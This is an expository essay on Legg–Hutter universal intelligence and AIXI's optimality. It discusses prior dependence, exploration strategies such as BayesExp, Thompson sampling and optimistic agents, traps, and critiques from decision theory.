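In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their score for a policy is its value averaged over environments, with more weight for simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu=V^\pi_\xi$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the score does too. AIXI maximises $V^\pi_\xi$, so if the score uses the same mixture as the agent, AIXI has the highest score by definition.

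AIXI can score almost as badly as possible if its prior differs from the mixture used to score it. Leike and Hutter take an environment in which one first action leads to heaven and any other to hell, and give it 99.9% of the weight in a universal mixture. Every policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. One can choose the environment so that the first action AIXI takes under some other prior leads to hell. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can also come arbitrarily close to the top score under a suitably chosen universal mixture.

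A high score doesn't require much general ability. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first 44 cycles carry 99% of the discount weight, so an agent that looks up AIXI's responses for those cycles in a table and acts arbitrarily afterwards scores within 0.01 of AIXI. The table would be impossibly large, but the agent wouldn't need to learn or reason.

*From AGI to ASI* uses the score informally, as a scale for comparing human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI. According to the paper, a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI should win as the set becomes broader. The paper also mentions the objection that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure of usefulness in our world. One could restrict the average to tasks of human interest, but a hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

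### Agents that explore more

Leike and Hutter conclude that no nontrivial and objective optimality result for AIXI remains. They trace the problem to a lack of exploration, which preserves the prior's biases. An obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this by adding phases of exploration to the Bayes-optimal policy. With a suitable discount, it is weakly asymptotically optimal in every environment of AIXI's class, regardless of the choice of universal machine. To achieve this, however, it must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

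In Thompson sampling, the agent repeatedly draws an environment from its posterior and follows the best policy for it, so it needs no separate exploration phases. In the lever example, an agent that gives state G a weight of 0.05 draws it about once in 20 times and then tries the risky lever. The chance that it hasn't done so after 100 draws is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves for countable classes that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value goes to zero. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its total shortfall in reward, divided by the number of cycles, also goes to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents this as an objective guarantee, in contrast to the subjective Legg–Hutter score.

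An optimistic agent chooses the policy with the highest value in any environment that it still considers possible:

$$\pi\in\arg\max_\pi\max_{\nu}V^\pi_\nu$$

An optimistic agent tries the risky lever at once because state G would give a reward of 1 forever, and it abandons the lever after a reward of 0. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proves asymptotic optimality for finite and compact classes of environments. For deterministic environments, it also bounds the number of cycles in which the agent falls short of optimal by more than a given amount.

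Sunehag and Hutter develop the idea in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*. Their first error bounds are proportional to the number of environments, which is often enormous. They then build environments from partial descriptions called laws and obtain better bounds, which grow with the number of laws instead. For instance, if ten features of the world each follow one of two laws, there are 1,024 environments but only 20 laws.

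They also argue that optimism wastes less effort than exploration for its own sake. Suppose one option gives a reward between 0 and 0.3, a second between 0.7 and 0.8, and a third between 0.2 and 0.85. An agent that explores whatever is uncertain might try the first option, even though its highest possible reward is below the second's lowest. An optimistic agent would never try the first, but it may choose the third, which could give the highest reward. An expected-utility maximiser that considers all values in each range equally likely chooses the second, which has an expected reward of 0.75, compared with 0.525 for the third.

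Sunehag and Hutter justify optimism mainly for agents that can't plan their whole lives. Their example is an agent that will play a thousand games of Pac-Man but can only plan to the end of the current one. It undervalues what it could learn for later games, and optimism helps to compensate. They say the strict axioms that lead to expected utility suit an agent that can optimise a plan for its entire life. AIXI is such an agent, so this justification for optimism doesn't apply to it.

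None of these methods protects the agent from traps. An agent that walks into hell counts as asymptotically optimal from then on, because every policy is equally good there. Sunehag and Hutter suggest an agent that first rules out any action that would lead to disaster in some environment in its class, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In the heaven-and-hell example, this rules out both actions. They conclude that no agent can guarantee good outcomes in general.

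*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the dangers of exploration, includes the advice to have a person or another trusted party do all of an agent's exploring for it. A Bayes-optimal agent could learn from such a helper. But the discussion also includes the point that Bayes-optimality doesn't determine how much an agent will explore, because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

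### Optimality relative to a prior

One can also accept that AIXI is optimal only under its own prior and deny that this is a defect. Hutter described this view in 2003 as "optimality by construction". The standard Bayesian solution to a bandit problem starts with a uniform prior over each lever's success probability and maximises expected reward with the Gittins index. People widely call this solution optimal without requiring proof that it succeeds for every possible set of levers. By the same standard, AIXI is optimal. On this view, theorems that compare AIXI with AIμ measure how much harder it is to act without knowing the environment, and a failure to match AIμ is no evidence against AIXI.

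*From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter and Legg wrote with a dozen others, says that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, although AIXI doesn't achieve the highest reward in every environment. It adds that AIXI handles exploration automatically and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. The lever example shows that this may require little certainty, since the geometric agent never explores even though it assigns a 5% probability to a state in which it could double its income.

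This seems to be the right account of what Bayesian theory promises, but it makes everything depend on the prior. Dominitz and Manski criticise AIXI on this point. They observe that the Legg–Hutter score is one Bayesian criterion among several reasonable ways to choose between undominated actions, and that decision theory doesn't rank these criteria by intelligence. They also reject the preference for simple environments, arguing that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it in widely different ways. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

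Hutter defines simplicity exactly, as program length on a given machine, so the charge of vagueness doesn't quite apply to him. But the choice of machine is open and can reverse AIXI's behaviour, so a more precise version of the objection still applies. Dominitz and Manski would instead judge an agent's intelligence by its ability to specify a realistic set of possible states, neither too small nor too large. They admit that "realistic" is also vague.

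Maximin and minimax regret do not require a prior. Maximin picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome, which in the two-round example is always pulling the safe lever. Minimax regret picks the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best policy for the true state. Always pulling the safe lever can fall short by 1, in state G, while the adaptive policy falls short by at most 0.5, in state B. Minimax regret therefore selects the adaptive policy, whatever the probability of G.

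Neither maximin nor minimax regret can choose between policies over AIXI's class of environments. The class includes an environment that always gives a reward of 0, so every policy has the same worst case. Every policy also has the same maximum regret, because for each one there is an environment where its first action leads to the lowest reward forever and another action leads to the highest. To use either rule, a designer must first exclude most computable environments. Hutter avoids this by using a prior that gives every environment in the class a positive weight.
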